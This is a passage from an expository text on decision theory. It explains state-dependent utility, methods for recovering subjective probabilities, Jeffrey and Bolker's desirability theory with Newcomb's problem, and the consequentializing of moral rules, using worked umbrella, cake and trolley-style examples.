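Karni gives an example from insurance, where the client's own care affects the risk. An insurer may represent a client's present choices perfectly but attribute the wrong beliefs and utilities to them. When new information calls for a new policy, the insurer may then offer one that the client will accept but that gives the client no reason to take the precautions the insurer is counting on.

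### What the choices still determine

The rival pairs agree more about the walker's values than about the walker's beliefs. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that v multiplies all the utilities within a state by the same positive number, so it can't change the order of the outcomes in that state or the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Both walkers prefer staying dry to getting wet when it rains, and a third outcome halfway between those two would stay halfway. For the same reason, attitudes to risk within a state don't change either. Baccelli observes that this is all most decision theorists want from a measure of utility, unless they also want to measure beliefs.

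Comparisons of utility losses between states change from one pair to the other. In the original pair, the walker loses 0.8 by going without the umbrella in the rain and 0.2 by carrying it when it's dry. In the rival pair, these losses are 0.4 and 0.35. So we can't tell from the choices alone whether the walker takes an umbrella out of a strong dislike of getting wet or out of pessimism about the weather. We could even assign everyone in town the same belief, q(rain) = 0.5, and, with suitable utilities, explain all their different choices as differences in what they like.

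We can't tell from Mr Smith's bets whether he wants his wife to live. Adding 1,000 to the utility of every outcome in which she survives raises the score of every bet by the same amount, 1,000 times the probability of her survival, so the ranking of the bets doesn't change.

The walker's choices put some limits on the probabilities. If the choices depend on what happens in some state, every rival pair must give that state a positive probability, since otherwise nothing that happened there could affect a score. But where Savage assigns a state zero probability, a rival pair can give it a positive probability and make all its outcomes equally good, as in the case of the devastated Mr Smith. We can't infer anything about the utilities in such states from the choices.

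### When beliefs and values vary with the act

So far each rival has used a single set of probabilities for all acts, but the cancellation works just as well with a different set for each act. Suppose a superstitious walker believes that leaving the umbrella at home makes the chance of rain 0.6, but assigns a utility of 1.75 to a dry walk with free hands. Leaving the umbrella still scores 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7, and this walker makes the same choice as before.

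Economists study this possibility under the name *moral hazard*, where a person's own conduct can change the chances of the event in question. A manager whose pay depends on profits can work harder to raise them. The probability of high profits then varies with the manager's contract, and so does the manager's utility, because hard work is unpleasant. If only the probabilities varied, the manager's choices would in general violate Savage's axioms. Baccelli shows that when both vary, the two effects can cancel exactly, so that the axioms hold.

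His example has three states and two acts with payments in money.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 49 | 25 | 1 |
| g | 2 | 2 | 32 |

Suppose that act f pays 49, 25 and 1 in three states, and act g pays 2, 2 and 32. Someone who values money at face value and gives the states probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 will find f as good as a certain 25 and g as good as a certain 8. A second person can have the same preferences with different beliefs and utilities. When choosing f, this person gives the states probabilities of 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35 and values money by its square root. The expected utility of f is then (12 × 7 + 17 × 5 + 6 × 1)/35 = 5, which is the square root of 25. When choosing g, the second person uses probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1/2 and values money by its logarithm to base 2. The expected utility of g is then 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 5 = 3, which is the logarithm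 of 8. For both acts, the second person's probabilities favour the larger payments more than the first person's do, as if the second person had worked to bring those payments about. The flatter utility function can represent the disutility of that work.

This kind of freedom leaves the utilities less determined. The original person is neutral about risk, whereas the rival dislikes it, more so when choosing g than when choosing f. Baccelli concludes that once beliefs and values may both vary with the act, the choices no longer identify either in an interesting way, though he acknowledges that theorists have studied act-dependence much less than state-dependence.

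### Evidence from outside the ranking

More bets of the same sort can't show which pair is correct, because each such bet gets the same score under every pair. The simplest way to get more evidence is to ask people what they believe. Some theories take judgements such as "rain is more likely than not" as their data. They assume that people answer honestly and act on the beliefs they report. Economists turned to bets largely to avoid relying on these assumptions.

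Another option is to stop looking for beliefs and record only the products p(s)u(x). All the state-dependent pairs of beliefs and utilities that fit the choices share these products, up to changes of scale that don't affect choices. The products require no extra data, and they are enough to predict the walker's choices among acts as long as the walker's beliefs don't change. They can't be combined with a forecast, because that would require first dividing out the walker's beliefs, which are unknown.

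#### Imagined probabilities

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking people for a second ranking, over lotteries with specified chances in which each prize combines a state with an outcome. For example, the walker might compare two lotteries that each give a 20 per cent chance of rain and an 80 per cent chance of no rain. In the first, the prizes are "rain, and I am wet" and "no rain, and my hands are free". In the second, the walker carries the umbrella whether or not it rains. The specified chances replace the walker's own beliefs, so the answers depend only on values. These lotteries contain no contradictions, unlike Savage's redescribed acts.

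We can tell the two walkers apart with a question of this kind by asking at what stated chance of rain they would be indifferent between taking the umbrella and leaving it. The walker with the original utilities would answer 20 per cent, and the one with the rival utilities about 47 per cent. A walker who answers 20 per cent considers being caught without the umbrella four times as bad as carrying it for nothing. We already know the products of probability and loss from the ordinary bets: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for rain and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for dry weather. Dividing their ratio, 12/7, by four gives odds of 3 to 7, or a probability of rain of 0.3. For a walker who answers 47 per cent, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.6.

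An observer using the method would learn what the cautious, ascetic and downhearted husbands believe. The observer couldn't learn what the devastated husband believes, but could at least tell that he ignores bets on his wife's death because nothing would matter to him if she died, not because he thinks her death is impossible.

It assumes that people can set their own beliefs aside and still report the values they act on, so that the imagined and actual rankings agree within each state. Baccelli questions what kind of preference the imagined ranking expresses. If the stated chances match the person's real beliefs, we can treat it as an ordinary choice. Otherwise it concerns what the person would choose if they believed something else, which nobody can observe. He still thinks that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices. We can come close to observing such preferences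 in the rain example, because forecasts vary from day to day and people tend to trust them. We can't do the same for Mr Smith, because his wife will have only one operation.

Whether the result is unique also depends on the details of the second ranking. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* compares two systems of this type. It finds that the one Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind published in 1983 doesn't guarantee a unique result, because it depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability, but that a version of Karni and Schmeidler's earlier system does. *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997) also uses hypothetical probabilities, but covers cases where the same outcomes can't occur in every state, such as those with a risk of death. It requires equal utilities only for outcomes that can occur in more than one state.

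#### Actions that change the odds

Drèze looked for the missing evidence in people's attempts to influence events. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether an archer earns $100 for hitting a target or for missing it. An archer who can influence the shot wants the coin tossed first, to know whether to try to hit or miss. An archer with no influence wouldn't care about the order. *Espérance morale avec risque moral* explains that Drèze weakens the axiom requiring everyone to be indifferent to the order. He can therefore use preferences about timing as his extra data, without observing the archer's efforts.

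How much this reveals depends on how much the person can influence the probabilities. According to *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, people in such situations choose as if they were picking their probabilities from a fixed set. Their choices identify the set fully if they can shift the probabilities in every direction, but only partially otherwise, in which case the observer may still need hypothetical preferences.

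Karni's theory of 2008 includes the actions explicitly. The person chooses a plan that specifies an action and a bet for each piece of information that might arrive. A patient awaiting a cholesterol test might plan to follow a strict diet and buy more insurance if the result is bad. Karni looks for *constant-utility bets*, whose payments exactly make up for the direct effect of events on the person's welfare. Here, such a bet would be a policy that paid just enough after a heart attack to leave the patient as well off as without one. A patient with this policy gains nothing by avoiding a heart attack, so a bad test result doesn't make the diet more attractive. An observer can therefore recognise the policy from choices alone. Constant-utility bets can then replace Savage's constant acts, and they yield unique probabilities for each action.

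For this to work, some sum of money has to make up for the heart attack, and for many patients none would. Karni also assumes that, in a given state of health, how strongly the patient prefers one payment to another doesn't depend on the diet or the test result, and that information the patient can't use has no value to them. The approach also doesn't help with events the person can't affect, such as the outcome of the operation, which Mr Smith isn't performing. Even believing that one can influence events may not be enough. The person who chose between f and g could believe this and still satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and Baccelli points out that an observer who sees only the bets would still be unable to tell which pair of beliefs and utilities the person has.

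#### A bet on something else

Tsakas's more recent method uses real bets, but on a different event. In his version of Aumann's story, a man is paralysed by a neurological disease, and his wife privately gives him a 10 per cent chance of recovering within a year. He enters a clinical trial of a promising drug, and she knows that he has a 50 per cent chance of receiving a placebo. Tsakas asks her to bet on whether her husband received the placebo, rather than on whether he recovers. She does this twice, once supposing that he recovers and once supposing that he doesn't. Money may be worth more to her if he recovers, but the increase is the same whether he received the drug or the placebo, so it cancels out when she compares the two sides of the bet.

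Suppose she thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery to 30 per cent. Her overall probability of recovery is then 20 per cent, the average of 10 and 30. If he recovers, the probability that he had the placebo is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, and if he doesn't, it is 0.45/0.80 = 0.5625. Her bets reveal these two figures. The observer doesn't know her overall probability of recovery, r, but does know that the two figures must average out to the announced 50 per cent:

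0.25r + 0.5625(1 − r) = 0.5.

This gives r = 0.2, so her probability that he recovers on the placebo is 0.2 × 0.25/0.5 = 0.1. This is also her probability that he recovers without any trial.

She must accept the announced 50 per cent and revise her beliefs by Bayes' rule, although Tsakas says that observers can correct for some departures from the rule if they have more data. She must also think that the drug makes a difference, because otherwise both of her conditional figures would be 0.5 and any value of r would satisfy the equation. The husband must not know about the trial, because hope alone might improve his health.

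Tsakas calls the thing she bets on a *proxy*, and the trial is only one possible proxy. If no trial is under way, someone could tell her that a doctor has predicted a recovery, but there is a 50 per cent chance that the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are worthless. She then bets on whether the doctor is a charlatan, and the calculation is the same.

Tsakas accepts that the method, like Savage's, rests on an assumption that the bets can't test. Savage has to assume that the wife has no stake in her husband's recovery, which is absurd. Tsakas assumes only that, once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no stake in how he was treated. An experimenter who doubts this can look for a different proxy. If the wife would be bitter to learn that her husband had stayed paralysed on a placebo, for instance, the experimenter would do better to ask her about the doctor.

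## Jeffrey and Bolker's single ranking of acts and outcomes

Drèze, Karni and Tsakas all look for extra evidence about the beliefs behind a ranking of acts. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey instead changed what a person ranks. In *The Logic of Decision* (Jeffrey, 1965), acts, states and outcomes are all *propositions*, which can be true or false. Someone going for a walk can think "I take the umbrella", "it rains" and "I get wet" more or less likely, and can want each more or less. One ranking therefore covers acts, states and outcomes, and we don't have to translate preferences over outcomes into preferences over acts.

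In this theory, preferring one proposition to another means preferring to learn that the first is true rather than the second. The walker can prefer a dry day to a wet one without any power over the weather. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act differs from other propositions only in that the person can choose to make it true.

### Averaging over cases

Jeffrey calls the value of a proposition its *desirability*. If A and B can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities:

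des(A or B) = [P(A) des(A) + P(B) des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

To apply this rule to the umbrella, we need a probability for each combination of act and weather. Suppose the walker is undecided, gives each act a probability of 0.5, and thinks the weather is independent of the choice. Taking the umbrella in rain then has a probability of 0.15, and taking it on a dry day 0.35. Both are worth 0.8, so the desirability of taking it is (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.8)/0.5 = 0.8. The desirability of leaving it is (0.15 × 0 + 0.35 × 1)/0.5 = 0.7. These match the earlier expected utilities, but the same rule also gives a value to the weather. Rain has a desirability of (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0)/0.3 = 0.4, and no rain 0.9.

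The value of 0.8 for carrying the umbrella in rain may be an average. If a gust turns the umbrella inside out on one rainy day in ten, carrying it might be worth 0.35 on that day and 0.85 on the other nine. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, makes the same point about one of Savage's examples of a consequence, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp and might then drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely these things are. In the version of the theory that the mathematician Ethan Bolker axiomatised, every proposition divides further in this way, so no proposition has a value independent of the person's beliefs. The theory therefore avoids the translation problem partly by doing without outcomes in Savage's sense.

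Because beliefs affect every desirability, some natural inferences about preferences fail. For example, preferring death to dishonour doesn't imply preferring honour to survival. Jeffrey's chapter *Decision* describes someone for whom death has a desirability of 0.5, dishonour −2.9, survival 6.8 and honour 5.5. This person would almost certainly not go on living after a dishonour, so news of survival practically guarantees honour as well, but news of honour doesn't guarantee survival.

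The averaging rule gives the same answer however we divide a proposition. We can work out the value of taking the umbrella by averaging over rain and no rain, or over gusts and no gusts. Joyce (2000) argues in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* that any reasonable theory of choice needs this property, because people always describe their decisions coarsely. Savage's formula is sure to be correct only when the listed outcomes settle everything the person cares about.

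The theory also needs none of Savage's impossible acts, because its ranking includes only propositions that the person considers possible. Broome attributes this difference to how the theories form combinations. Savage attaches any outcome to any event, while Jeffrey and Bolker join propositions with "or", which lets the person keep their actual beliefs about what causes what.

Jeffrey's theory also doesn't need states whose probabilities are independent of the act. A smoker deciding whether to quit can't use their lifespan as one of Savage's states, because smoking affects it. They would have to use something like their body's tendency to react to smoke. In Jeffrey's theory, the smoker can consider how long they expect to live given each choice.

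### Bolker's axioms

Jeffrey's theory rests on a theorem from Bolker's *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966). The title describes desirability, which equals the product of probability and desirability, divided by probability. If propositions A and B are incompatible, the product for "A or B" is the sum of the products for A and B, and the same is true of the probability.

The axioms, as Broome states them, begin with a ranking of all propositions except the impossible one. The ranking must be complete, transitive and, in a technical sense, continuous. The set of propositions must be *atomless*, meaning that any possible proposition divides into two more specific ones. For example, we can always divide "I take the umbrella and it rains" by where the pointer on the walker's dial stops.

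Under the *averaging* axiom, "A or B" ranks between A and B when they are incompatible. If the walker prefers a dry walk to a soaking, then the news that one or the other will happen must be better than news of a soaking and worse than news of a dry walk. Broome notes that this axiom is much weaker than the usual requirements on gambles, because it applies only to combinations in which A and B keep the probabilities they already have. A person can satisfy it and still violate the sure-thing principle when acts affect the chances of the states.

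The *impartiality* axiom makes it possible to compare probabilities. Carrying the umbrella in rain and carrying it on a dry day are equally desirable, at 0.8. We can find out which the walker thinks more likely by combining each with a soaking, which is worth 0. "I carry it in rain, or I get soaked" has a desirability of 0.4, and "I carry it on a dry day, or I get soaked" has a desirability of 0.56. The second is higher because the walker thinks the dry case is more probable, so the soaking counts for less. If the two cases were equally likely, the walker would be indifferent between the combinations. Impartiality requires this test of equal probability to give the same result whatever third proposition we use, as long as it is incompatible with the other two and differs from them in desirability.

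Broome admits that the impartiality axiom is hard to motivate without already assuming that people average by probability, though he thinks Savage's P4 has the same defect. We can't drop the axiom, because averaging and continuity alone allow rankings too general for decision theory, as Bolker recalls in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*. Impartiality restricts them to the rankings that one set of probabilities and one set of desirabilities can produce.

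### How much the ranking leaves open

If a ranking satisfies the axioms, there are probabilities and desirabilities that reproduce it by the averaging rule. Unlike Savage's, these probabilities are usually not unique. To see how they can vary, we measure desirabilities from their overall mean, which for the walker is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75. We then choose a number c and change both quantities at once:

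new P(A) = P(A) × [1 + c des(A)]

new des(A) = des(A) / [1 + c des(A)].

c can be any number that keeps the expression in brackets positive for every proposition. Bolker's uniqueness theorem allows no other changes, apart from the choice of zero and unit for desirability. Setting c to 1 gives the following figures for the walker.

| Case | Probability | Desirability from mean | New probability | New desirability |
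|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take it, rain | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.1575 | 0.048 |
| Take it, no rain | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.3675 | 0.048 |
| Leave it, rain | 0.15 | −0.75 | 0.0375 | −3 |
| Leave it, no rain | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.2 |

The new probabilities still add up to 1, but the probability of rain has fallen from 0.30 to 0.1575 + 0.0375 = 0.195. Taking the umbrella now scores 0.048 and leaving it scores −0.053, so taking it is still better. The new desirability always increases with the old one, so all other propositions keep their order too. The averaging rule still holds because the product of probability and desirability is the same in both versions.

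Other values of c can make the walker's probability of rain anything between 0.16 and 0.72. But the factor in brackets is the same for equally desirable propositions, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. The two cases in which the walker takes the umbrella are equally desirable, so their probabilities stay in the ratio 3 to 7. The ranking therefore fixes the probability of rain given that the walker takes the umbrella, at 0.3. Given that the walker leaves it, the probability of rain drops from 0.3 to 0.08 in the table, and other values of c can make it anything between 0 and 1. So an observer who knows the whole ranking can't tell whether the walker thinks the weather is independent of the choice.

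This example only illustrates the theorem, because its four cases yield just 15 propositions to rank. Many other sets of numbers that no value of c would produce give the same order. The ranking excludes everything but Bolker's transformations only when the set of propositions is atomless.

As with the state-dependent rivals, the two versions lead to different choices given a forecast. If the forecast is a 10 per cent chance of rain whatever the walker does, the original values favour leaving the umbrella behind (0.9 against 0.8), but the new ones favour taking it (0.048 against −0.12).

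In another respect, Jeffrey's ranking reveals more than Savage's. It includes the news that Mr Smith's wife will live, so it shows whether he wants her to live, which no set of bets could do. The walker also ranks carrying the umbrella in rain and carrying it on a dry day as equally good news, which rules out the state-dependent rival to the walker's utilities that assigned them 0.4 and 1.4.

### Recovering unique beliefs

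The probabilities become unique if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, because any c other than zero would then make the factor 1 + c des(A) negative for some proposition. Broome notes that Jeffrey's theory can allow preferences without these limits, because nobody can combine ever better prospects at chosen odds into a gamble of infinite value. But Joyce thinks that reasonable people don't have such preferences, so in his view a person's preferences normally don't determine a unique set of probabilities.

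Joyce therefore adds a second ranking, which orders propositions by how likely the person thinks they are. Under one of its axioms, if rain is at least as likely as snow, then "rain or fog" must be at least as likely as "snow or fog", provided that fog is incompatible with both. If the ranking also meets a few continuity and divisibility conditions, exactly one set of probabilities fits it. Joyce also requires the person's beliefs to agree with whatever their preferences do settle. Thoma reports that this yields unique probabilities, and desirabilities that are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. She also points to Richard Bradley's 1998 alternative, which extends the preference ranking to conditional sentences such as "if it rains, I take the umbrella".

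Joyce's solution gives up on deriving beliefs from preferences alone, which he doesn't regret. He observes that a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think some events unlikely and treat one thing as evidence for another. He adds that Savage gets unique beliefs only by assuming that equally good prizes are available in any two events, however different. This objection is fair in the case of Mr Smith, for whom any prize might be worth less after his wife's death than before it. It has less force for the walker, who can fairly easily compare a £20 bet on the weather with a £20 bet on a dial.

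### Valuing an act as news

The best-known objection to Jeffrey's theory is that an act is valued as evidence of good results, whether or not it brings them about. Suppose the walker's knee stiffens slightly in damp air and, without noticing the stiffness, the walker then tends to reach for the umbrella. The walker finds from old diaries that rain fell on 45 per cent of the days with the umbrella and 15 per cent of the days without it. Taking the umbrella still has a desirability of 0.8, but leaving it now has 0.85, because leaving it is a sign of a dry day. By Jeffrey's rule, the walker should leave it, although doing so can't keep the rain away.

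Robert Nozick published the standard example, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. A chooser may take two boxes or only the second. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000 in the first box, and has put $1,000,000 in the second if the chooser was expected to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking only the second box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Jeffrey's rule therefore favours taking one box. But the money is already in place, and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the second box contains. The conflict can arise even with a poor predictor, because, as Jeffrey notes, taking one box has the higher expected value as soon as it raises the probability of the million by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

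*Causal decision theory* evaluates an act by what it would bring about. The walker's choice doesn't affect the weather, so it uses the same 0.3 chance of rain for both acts and recommends taking the umbrella. In Newcomb's problem it recommends taking both boxes. Broome counts Savage's theory as causal too, because the probabilities of its states must not depend on the act. Joyce, who published a book-length causal theory in 1999, rejects Jeffrey's rule as a guide to choice but keeps it as an account of what a person wants. A causal theorist still has to say how good it would be to leave the umbrella behind and get rained on, and Joyce thinks only Jeffrey's averaging rule does this properly.

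Broome gives a less fanciful case than the boxes, taken from economics. A government is deciding whether to expand the money supply, and the public is good at anticipating its decision. If the public expects no expansion, expanding raises employment. If the public expects expansion, holding back causes a depression, and expanding causes only inflation. Whatever people expect, the government does better by expanding. But news that it will expand suggests that people have foreseen it, which means inflation, while news that it will hold back suggests stable prices. Broome accepts that most economists who have studied the problem would say that the government should expand. He thinks it would nevertheless be better, in a natural sense, if the government held back, and that Jeffrey's theory measures this sense of "better". On his reading, the theory correctly ranks acts by how good it would be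 if they happened, but a separate theory is needed to determine which one to choose.

Jeffrey wanted a theory of choice, and he changed his answer several times. In 1983 he proposed that an act should be *ratifiable*, meaning that the person would still prefer it supposing they had made a final decision to do it. Someone who has decided on one box expects the million to be there and would then do better to take both, so deciding on one box fails the test, while deciding on both passes. Jeffrey later conceded that the test does not work in some cases.

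In *Decision* Jeffrey argues that Newcomb problems aren't decisions at all. His main example is a hypothesis the statistician Ronald Fisher defended in the 1950s, that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Suppose smokers with the bad form of the gene have a 90 per cent chance of continuing to smoke and a 20 per cent chance of cancer, whether or not they continue. With the good form, the figures are 50 per cent and 1 per cent. A smoker who thinks the bad form has a probability of 0.3 will put the chance of cancer at 9.3 per cent given continuing and 2.5 per cent given quitting. Quitting is good news, but on this hypothesis it doesn't lower anyone's risk of cancer. If the smoker learned which form they had, they would put the chance of cancer at the same figure whether they continued or quit.

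Jeffrey uses this to separate decisions from discoveries. In an ordinary decision, the chance of each result given each act stays fixed while the person deliberates, and only the probabilities of the acts change. For Fisher's smoker, the chances given each form of the gene stay fixed instead. As the smoker leans towards continuing, they become more confident that they have the bad form, and the chance of cancer given continuing rises. Jeffrey concludes that this smoker is finding out what they were already disposed to do.

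The reply works well for the walker with the stiff knee, because noticing the knee is enough to stop the choice from being evidence about the weather. It is less convincing for a government that really can choose whether to expand the money supply. By limiting the theory to cases in which the chances given each act stay fixed, Jeffrey also limits it to cases in which causal theorists would mostly agree with him. He kept revising his view to the end. In a review of Jeffrey's last book, *Subjective Probability*, Branden Fitelson (2005) writes that Jeffrey renounced much of what he had for years said about the problem.

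### The probability of one's own act

Jeffrey's theory treats acts as propositions, so the walker must assign a probability to taking the umbrella while still deciding whether to take it. Thoma calls this feature controversial and cites a 1977 criticism by Wolfgang Spohn. One common argument against such probabilities is that bets can't measure them. If someone offers the walker £20 for taking the umbrella, the walker can take the umbrella just to collect the money, so the odds the walker would accept don't reflect a belief. Others argue that people can't treat an act as open to choice while also predicting it. Elliott, however, holds that we can have degrees of belief about acts we are still considering. People do seem to make such judgements, as when someone halfway through a menu says that they will probably have the fish.

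Jeffrey expects these probabilities to change during deliberation and to end near 1 for the chosen act. He also uses them to object to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is right about 99 per cent of the people who take one box and 99 per cent of those who take both, and that 99 per cent of the people it predicts will take both do so. These figures are consistent only if the chooser is equally likely to take one box or both, so the problem's description fixes a probability that deliberation is supposed to change.

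An act's probability does not affect its desirability. If the walker becomes 90 per cent sure of taking the umbrella, taking it still scores 0.8 and leaving it 0.7. But the desirability of rain rises from 0.4 to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72, because rain now probably means a walk under the umbrella. The walker used to find "I leave the umbrella" better news than "it rains", and now finds it worse. An observer inferring the walker's beliefs from the ranking must therefore use comparisons made at the same moment of deliberation.

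## Rewriting rules of conduct as rankings of outcomes

Savage and Jeffrey both describe a person by a single ranking, which is supposed to guide choice whatever else is on offer. Many rules of conduct don't fit this description. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) described a guest who thinks it rude to take the largest slice of cake. The guest takes the small slice when the only other slice is medium, but takes the medium one when the host adds a large one. No ranking of slices fits both choices, because the first puts small above medium and the second puts medium above small. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, use a more lenient version, in which a polite guest may take either of the two smaller slices when there are three. A ranking would then have to place small and medium equal to fit the choice among three slices, and small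 above medium to fit the choice between two.

The guest looks inconsistent only to an observer who considers the cake and ignores manners. Sen concluded that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

In 1997 Sen distinguished two ways to describe the result of a choice. A *culmination outcome* is only what the person ends up with, here a medium slice. A *comprehensive outcome* also includes how that result came about, such as whether the guest left a larger slice for someone else. A ranking of comprehensive outcomes can easily represent the guest's choices.

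| Comprehensive outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Medium slice, leaving a larger one | 2 |
| Small slice, leaving a larger one | 1 |
| Medium slice, the largest on the plate | 0 |
| Large slice, the largest on the plate | −1 |

With two slices on the plate, the small one scores 1 and the other scores 0, so the guest takes the small one. With three, the small, medium and large slices score 1, 2 and −1, so the guest takes the medium one.

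### The general recipe

Moral philosophers use the same method on rules such as "keep your promises". According to consequentialism, an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Utilitarianism, the best-known version, ranks outcomes by total welfare. A rule about promises seems to conflict with consequentialism because breaking a promise sometimes does more good. To *consequentialize* the rule is to find a ranking of outcomes under which consequentialism counts the same acts as right. In 1993, James Dreier described how to do this by counting the features of an action that the rule treats as relevant among the action's consequences. A broken promise is then a bad result in itself, apart from any disappointment it causes. In *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007), Portmore argues that this method works for every plausible moral theory.

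This rewriting relies on a broad idea of an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* reports that philosophers now usually count everything that would be the case if a person performed an act, including the act itself, as part of the act's outcome.

Philosophers have different reasons for wanting the conversion. Some find consequentialism attractive but reject utilitarian verdicts, such as that killing an innocent person is permissible if it slightly increases total pleasure. Dreier wants to show that the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals is unimportant. On this view, two theories with the same verdicts differ no more than 100 degrees Celsius differs from 212 degrees Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar converts his non-consequentialist theory for cases with known results into a ranking of outcomes so that he can use decision theory when the results are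 uncertain.

Lazar's purpose requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order. Whether to risk breaking a promise for a small chance of helping a stranger depends on how much worse it is to break the promise than to leave the stranger unhelped, just as the umbrella decision depended on the exact value of a dry but encumbered walk. Verdicts about acts with known results don't provide this information, so the original theory must also specify how much better one act is than another.

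### Whose killing, and when

Suppose five murderers will each kill one person unless Anna kills a different, innocent person. Many people think she must not do it. But if every killing counts as −1, killing that person scores −1 and refusing scores −5, so killing ranks above refusing. Counting each killing as a thousand times worse doesn't change the order, because the scores become −1,000 and −5,000.

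Anna's ranking therefore has to be *agent-relative*, meaning that it treats her own killings differently from other people's. If hers count as −10 and anyone else's as −1, killing one person scores −10 and refusing, which leads to five murders by others, scores −5, so she should refuse. A bystander has no such reason to prefer five murders to one killing by Anna, so the bystander ranks the two outcomes in the opposite order.

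With eleven murderers, these numbers would rank the outcome in which Anna kills above the one in which she refuses. To make the ban absolute, Dreier gives the forbidden act "lexical" priority. Anna first compares outcomes by how many people she kills, and considers other people's killings only to break ties. If she applies the same priority under uncertainty, the smallest added chance of killing someone outweighs any number of lives she might save. Savage's P6 rules out such preferences because it allows no outcome to be infinitely bad.

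Agent-relative values still allow Anna to kill to reduce the number of killings she commits. Suppose she poisoned five people yesterday and can save them only by killing a sixth today. If each killing she commits counts as −10, refusing scores −50 and killing scores −10. Someone who thinks the ban still applies must make the values relative to time as well, for example by counting a killing Anna commits now as −100 and her earlier ones as −10 each. Yesterday the poisonings would have had the higher weight, so expressing the short rule "do not kill" takes a separate ranking for each person at each moment.

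*Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* argues that a consequentialist can accept the ban and still keep the same values for everyone, if people assess outcomes in the first person, as "I kill" rather than "Anna kills". Mark Schroeder doubts that "good relative to Anna" is a coherent idea, since it means neither good overall nor good for Anna. According to a review of Portmore's 2011 book *Commonsense Consequentialism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Portmore avoids the phrase by ranking outcomes without calling them better or worse. The ranking can instead express what a person has reason to prefer. Parents, for instance, can reasonably prefer their own child's safety to another child's without thinking that their child matters more to the world.

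Christopher Howard objects that this version gives the wrong reason for the ban. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard thinks that killing a stranger to stop the mafia killing five others is wrong because of the stranger's value, not because the killer ought to prefer not to kill. Defenders reply that the stranger's value may explain why the person ought to have that preference. Both sides forbid the killing, so comparing their verdicts can't settle the dispute. Dietrich and List compare it to a case in science where two theories explain all the same observations. Even a perfect conversion of a rule into a ranking may therefore lose the reason for the rule.

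### Theories that resist the recipe

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some moral theories fit no ranking. He treats an outcome as a complete possible world, and a moral theory as a list of which worlds a given person may choose from any finite set. He calls a theory consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds on which the permitted choices are always the highest-ranked of those available. The ranking doesn't have to match the ordinary meaning of "good", because Brown uses "the good" to mean whatever people ought to maximise. He proves that a theory is consequentialist in this sense exactly when it meets three conditions.

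The first condition, *agent neutrality*, requires that everyone choosing from the same set of worlds be permitted to choose the same ones. A ban on violating rights fails this condition. Suppose two worlds are identical except that Anna violates a right in one and Ben violates a right in the other. Under the ban, Anna must choose the world where Ben violates a right, and Ben must choose the world where Anna does.

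We could try to save the ban by ranking pairs of a world and a person. Brown replies that many such rankings would fit, because nobody chooses between being Anna in one world and being Ben in another. The problem resembles the one with state-dependent utility, where bets fixed the order of outcomes within each state but not the comparisons between states. This lack of uniqueness matters to someone who thinks that everyone should pursue one common good, but much less to someone who only wants to predict or guide Anna's choices, because her own ranking is still unique.

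The second condition is that there are *no moral dilemmas*, meaning that at least one choice is always permitted. A theory that absolutely forbids violating any right fails this condition if a person sometimes can't avoid violating one. A complete ranking of finitely many worlds always has at least one world at the top, so it can't represent a theory that sometimes forbids every choice. Martin Peterson has suggested a ranking that runs in a circle, so that every option is worse than some other. Brown doesn't count a circle as a ranking, and Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas are implausible.

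Brown also considers worlds that can't be compared, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. A theory might then forbid both. But he thinks an option must count as one of the best if no other option is better. If a guide promises to show a visitor a sight second to none in Britain and takes them to Salisbury Cathedral, the visitor can't complain merely because the cathedral and Stonehenge can't be compared.

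The third condition, *dominance*, is the one the polite guest violates. If one option is right and another is wrong when both are available, the second must be wrong whenever the first is available. When only the small and medium slices are available, the small one is right and the medium one is wrong, but the medium one becomes right when a large slice is added.

Moral theories can fail in the same way. Suppose a theory permits any outcome with at least 80 per cent of the welfare of the best available. If the options have welfare totals of 100, 80 and 120, the minimum is 96, so the theory permits 100 but not 80. If an option with a total of 60 replaces the one with 120, the minimum falls to 80, and the theory permits both 100 and 80.

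Ted Sider's self/other utilitarianism also fails dominance. It permits an act unless some alternative is better both for everyone taken together and for everyone except the agent. Suppose three options give the agent and one other person welfare of (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The agent may choose either of the first two but not the third, which is worse than the first on both counts. If only the last two are available, the agent may choose either, because their totals are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless counts Sider's theory as consequentialist, because its verdicts depend only on how outcomes rank. But the theory uses two rankings, and Brown's definition allows only one.

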